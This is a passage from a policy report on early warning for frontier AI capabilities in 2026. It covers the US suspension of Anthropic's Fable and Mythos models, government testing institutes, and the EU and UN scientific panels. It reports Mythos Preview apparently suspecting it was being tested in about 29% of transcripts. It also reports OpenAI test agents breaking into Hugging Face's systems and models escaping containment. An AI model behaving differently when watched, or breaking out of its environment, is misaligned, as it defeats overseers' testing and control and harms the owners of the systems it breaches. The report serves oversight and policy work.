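On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export control powers of this kind. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a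 way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected on three main grounds:

- The workaround was narrow and exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find.
- The government had provided only verbal evidence, and its letter did not explain the security concern in detail.
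- If every company had to meet this standard, it would stop nearly all releases of frontier models, because no company can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but its first point matters most. If other public models could already find the same flaws, suspending this one did little to improve security. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

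Expert testing seems to have played little part in the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved, although its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's position resembled that of the intelligence forecasters whose work rarely reached a finished report, except that these decision-makers plainly cared about the subject.

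The government relaxed the order in stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that a letter of 26 June allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had blocked most uses of the workaround, promised the US government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and agreed to share information about misuse. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

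The promise of earlier access may matter more for future warnings than the suspension does. But other governments lost access because of an American decision they had no part in. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, when Anthropic had already released the model's successor.

### What governments and their critics proposed next

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the June episode a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along. She proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where government and companies would combine what they know. Companies know what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are trying to get such abilities, and much of that knowledge is highly classified. Hersman expects the next alarm to concern biology, where government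 and industry lack the established ways of sharing information that they have for cyberattacks.

Several think tanks have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers. The events of April support these proposals, since CISA waited about ten weeks after the launch to use a model that another American agency already had. A fusion centre could have shortened that wait, though it could not have provided notice of Mythos Preview before Anthropic did. Hersman herself also thinks trust between the two sides is low after the suspension.

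The White House chose a different structure. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that it launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow the companies to set up their own body for safety and security standards. Clayton's office is well placed to connect secret intelligence with what companies know, though it had closed its own long-range forecasting group 14 months earlier. A standards body run by developers would probably understand the technology well, but the companies would keep much of the control over what outsiders see. The accord's value for early warning depends mainly on whether it obliges developers to hand over models by a fixed point before release.

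*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI's own response was technical guidance, published in October, on the gaps that appear while companies train and test frontier models. Mythos Preview shows why such gaps matter. The first version AISI tested finished the 32-step range in three of ten attempts and could not finish a second range. A later version finished the first range in six attempts and the second in three. A government relying on the first result would have underestimated the later version, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

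Outsiders cannot easily tell whether American testing capacity is growing or shrinking. CAISI has gained agreements with more companies, and NIST, which now calls the centre CAISSI, lists new assessments of Chinese models and draft guidance on evaluation. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, and Transformer's account suggests that CAISI has little influence. If Brundage is right, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI kept the model from the institute best equipped to test it. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing limits in today's tests and in how the United States governs emerging risks.

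### Whether testing can anticipate anything

Mythos Preview is good evidence that governments need access to unreleased models. Predictions based on the public trend were far off, the research behind the jump was secret, and the people who knew most about the model before April were those who had used it. Because AISI had early access, British ministers could also cite their own government's findings eight days after the announcement, instead of relying on the claims of a company with a product to promote.

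The opposing view is that a test can only detect an ability that already exists. AISI could not have used its tests to warn anyone before Anthropic had trained the model, and the company's schedule limited how much notice AISI could give. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary but argues that it cannot be the main means of control. It favours putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. One of its reasons is that Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts examined, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring.

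The second view is right about timing, but detection can still provide useful notice if the release is slow enough. Mythos Preview's staged release gave the wider world 63 days' notice before the public could use a similar model, more than any trend line or test gave. Early access for testers and staged release are therefore complementary. Without early tests, nobody would know which models to hold back, and if a company releases a model the day after testing ends, the results reach defenders too late to help.

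AISI could also have given more notice without extra access. If it had published its estimate of 4.7 months at the end of February, businesses would have heard about the faster pace roughly six weeks before the ministers' letter. The estimate would still have underestimated Mythos Preview, but it would have given businesses a reason to start overdue basic security work.

Earlier warning would require access during training, when Anthropic saw its first signs of unusual ability. An institute that knew about a promising research advance could prepare harder tests and alert other agencies before the model was finished, much as physicists warned of nuclear weapons once they knew about fission. Companies would have to trust officials with some of their most valuable secrets. Anthropic did not give AISI even the finished version of Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, so the institute is unlikely to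 get access during training through voluntary agreements alone.

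## International scientific panels on AI

Few governments have a testing institute like AISI or CAISI. The rest rely mainly on published work to learn what frontier models can do, and three international bodies now interpret that work for them.

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Britain's AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | The EU's AI Act | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
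| Members | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by governments | 60 experts, at least four-fifths from Europe | 40 experts from all regions |
| Task | Summarise the science | Help the EU enforce its rules on general-purpose AI | Assess AI's opportunities and risks outside the military |
| Evidence | Existing research | Existing research, plus company documents if officials agree to request them | Existing research |
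| Pace | Yearly, with shorter updates | No fixed schedule for alerts | Yearly, with short briefs |
| Formal power to raise an alarm | None | A "qualified alert" about a model | None |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. He is well qualified, but because he has a role in all three, a minister who hears the same warning from each has not heard three independent opinions.

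### How fast a yearly report ages

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts kept full control of the content. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. Almost nothing could have proved that wrong, and it gave officials no probabilities to plan with. The report was more useful about causes. It described how models could improve by using more computing power on each answer, about 11 months before Epoch AI published its statistical evidence of a faster pace. The experts noticed the right mechanism early but did not estimate how much difference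 it would make.

The February 2026 edition reported gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Three months later, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, as in METR's measure, the half-hour figure was by then too low by a factor of about six. The new edition again treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible for the years to 2030.

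Part of the problem is the time it takes to produce a report. The first edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced its first results for o3, and Bengio added a note saying that AI had already advanced further. The table shows how far METR's time horizon for the best model had grown by each date.

| Date | Event | Best 50% time horizon |
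|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Evidence cut-off | About 30 minutes |
| 29 January 2025 | Publication | About 45 minutes |
| 15 October 2025 | First short update | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 5 February 2026 | Two days after the next edition | About 12 hours |

The top two figures come from METR's trend since March 2024 (4 minutes, doubling every 3.1 months). The others are METR's results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February.

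The longest time horizon grew by half during the eight weeks the report was in production, and then about 16-fold in the year before a new edition replaced it. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the growth that year was sevenfold. Finishing the report faster would therefore have done little to keep it current. Publishing more often helps more, and the team added two updates in late 2025, on capabilities in October and safeguards in November, because it had concluded that a yearly report could not keep pace. By February, someone relying on the October update would have been behind by a factor of about five, and someone relying on the January report by a factor of 24.

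The 2026 International AI Safety Report was well timed. It came out in the same month as an AI summit in India, where governments were due to discuss it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But it makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, so governments had none to accept or reject.

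### How an EU alert works

The EU's panel is the only one of the three whose warning requires an official response. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90* and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert goes through six steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time, without waiting for a request.
2. They establish grounds. They need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".
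3. They set out the facts and their reasons, and name a contact at the company.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of the 60.
5. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The office has two weeks to process it, but the clock starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information.
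6. The office closes the alert or takes it further. It can have the Commission demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. Before doing so, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The best models of 2026 are almost certainly above that threshold. An alert that a model has systemic risk would be most useful for a smaller model that performs unusually well for its size, which a rule based on computing power would miss.

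No qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far and doesn't mention one. The panel could have sent one privately, since alerts are not on the list of documents that its secretariat must publish.

The panel has mostly worked on incidents after they happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel held a special meeting about such losses of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked how often models had escaped containment, whether these escapes had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

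### What could delay an alert

The voting procedure itself need not be slow. Suppose the panel had been ready when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and had taken a week to draft an alert and a week to vote. With two more weeks for the AI Office to decide, the decision would have come on 5 May, five weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

The panel did not exist yet. The Commission had opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, eight days before Fable 5 came out. The AI Office took charge of enforcement only in August. These one-time delays should not recur, but they prevented the EU from using the procedure in the spring.

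The panel will still have difficulty getting information. The regulation bars from the panel anyone whose job or contract with an AI provider could affect their independence. This is sensible for a body that advises a regulator, but it excludes most of the people who see a new model first. To get a company's documents, the member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel. The AI Office then has up to two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and the company still has to reply. An alert about a sudden gain would therefore probably start from public information, such as a leak or a company announcement.

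The law may also start to apply too late. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and under a strict reading of the exemption, the regulator would have no authority over that period. Once a model is on the market, however, the EU can legally demand access to it, whereas AISI and CAISI need the companies' consent.

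### The UN panel's first year

The General Assembly created the UN panel by resolution on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's 40 members, who were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel with Bengio. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

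The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the resolution and days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A full report is due in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes findings in seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. One is that policymakers need clear evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act. The panel has the same problem, because it covers seven areas once a year. It can explain a change of pace to governments but is unlikely to be the first to spot one.

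The panel's next publication was narrower and came out faster. On 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in ended, the panel released a brief on the incident as an unedited advance version. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel found three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, it was able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that incidents involving more capable systems can be stopped. It came too late to warn governments about the break-in, but it gave them an account that came from neither the company nor a rival government.

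UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's preliminary report when it came out. He told governments not to wait and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). Two days after the September brief, Bengio told the Security Council that frontier AI should require a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Decisions have been slower to follow. Uuk reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries, backed by the EU, have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, while President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival as a "hoax". The panel may have helped the 22 countries make their case, but the break-in alone would have given them a strong argument.

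### Agreement or early warning

The case for slow, agreed reports is strongest for governments with no testers of their own. When the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, other countries had no way to judge the reason. A shared account of what models can do gives all governments the same starting point for negotiation. It's also harder to dismiss than a warning from a single company, government or scientist.

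But a majority vote favours the middle of the range of opinion, as the median did in Japan's Delphi surveys. Only a quarter of LEAP's experts thought AI had at least a 50% chance with a Millennium problem by 2030. A quarter of the EU panel is 15 people, less than half the number needed for an alert. The law makes this less of a problem by requiring members only to have a reason to suspect a risk, so someone who thinks a danger is 20% likely could reasonably vote for an alert.

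Under the cost and loss rule, how much agreement a warning should require also depends on what the warning sets off. A request for documents takes up some staff time at a company, while removing a model from the market could cost the company a great deal and disrupt its customers. The EU's rules partly reflect this, since a third of the panel can ask for information but an alert needs a majority. The rules could also let a third of the members issue an alert, because the AI Office still decides what happens next.

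The main objection is the office's workload. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. If only 14% of alerts proved right, as with the flags from England's health technology scanners, the unit would have to process about seven alerts to find one important risk, each within two weeks. That would be manageable at a few alerts a year but not at a few a month. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks the EU to build up its capacity to check companies' claims, which would also make a lower threshold for alerts more practical.

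The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that European institutions need to get better at looking ahead as well as reacting. Its paper *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept speeding up. The centre wants more technical experts throughout government, policies that officials can revise quickly, and foresight that pairs scenarios with specific, quantified projections.

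The Centre for Future Generations' own scenarios show why it is useful to be specific. In one of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026 and investment is drying up. Record scores on Epoch's index in November 2026 contradict that, so an official can now give the scenario much less weight. The British government's 2026 scenarios are harder to rule out in this way because they have no dated turning points.

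The think tank also suspected that serious international cooperation might become possible only after a bad enough incident. The events of autumn 2026 partly support this, since the UN brief, the EU panel's special meeting and the Commission's questions all followed the Hugging Face break-in. At its October meeting, the EU panel discussed AI that improves itself, which is a subject for foresight. But the areas it discussed in November for its initial work were model evaluation and specific risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Forecasting was not among them, although the panel could publish dated probabilities for a few dangerous abilities without any new legal power.
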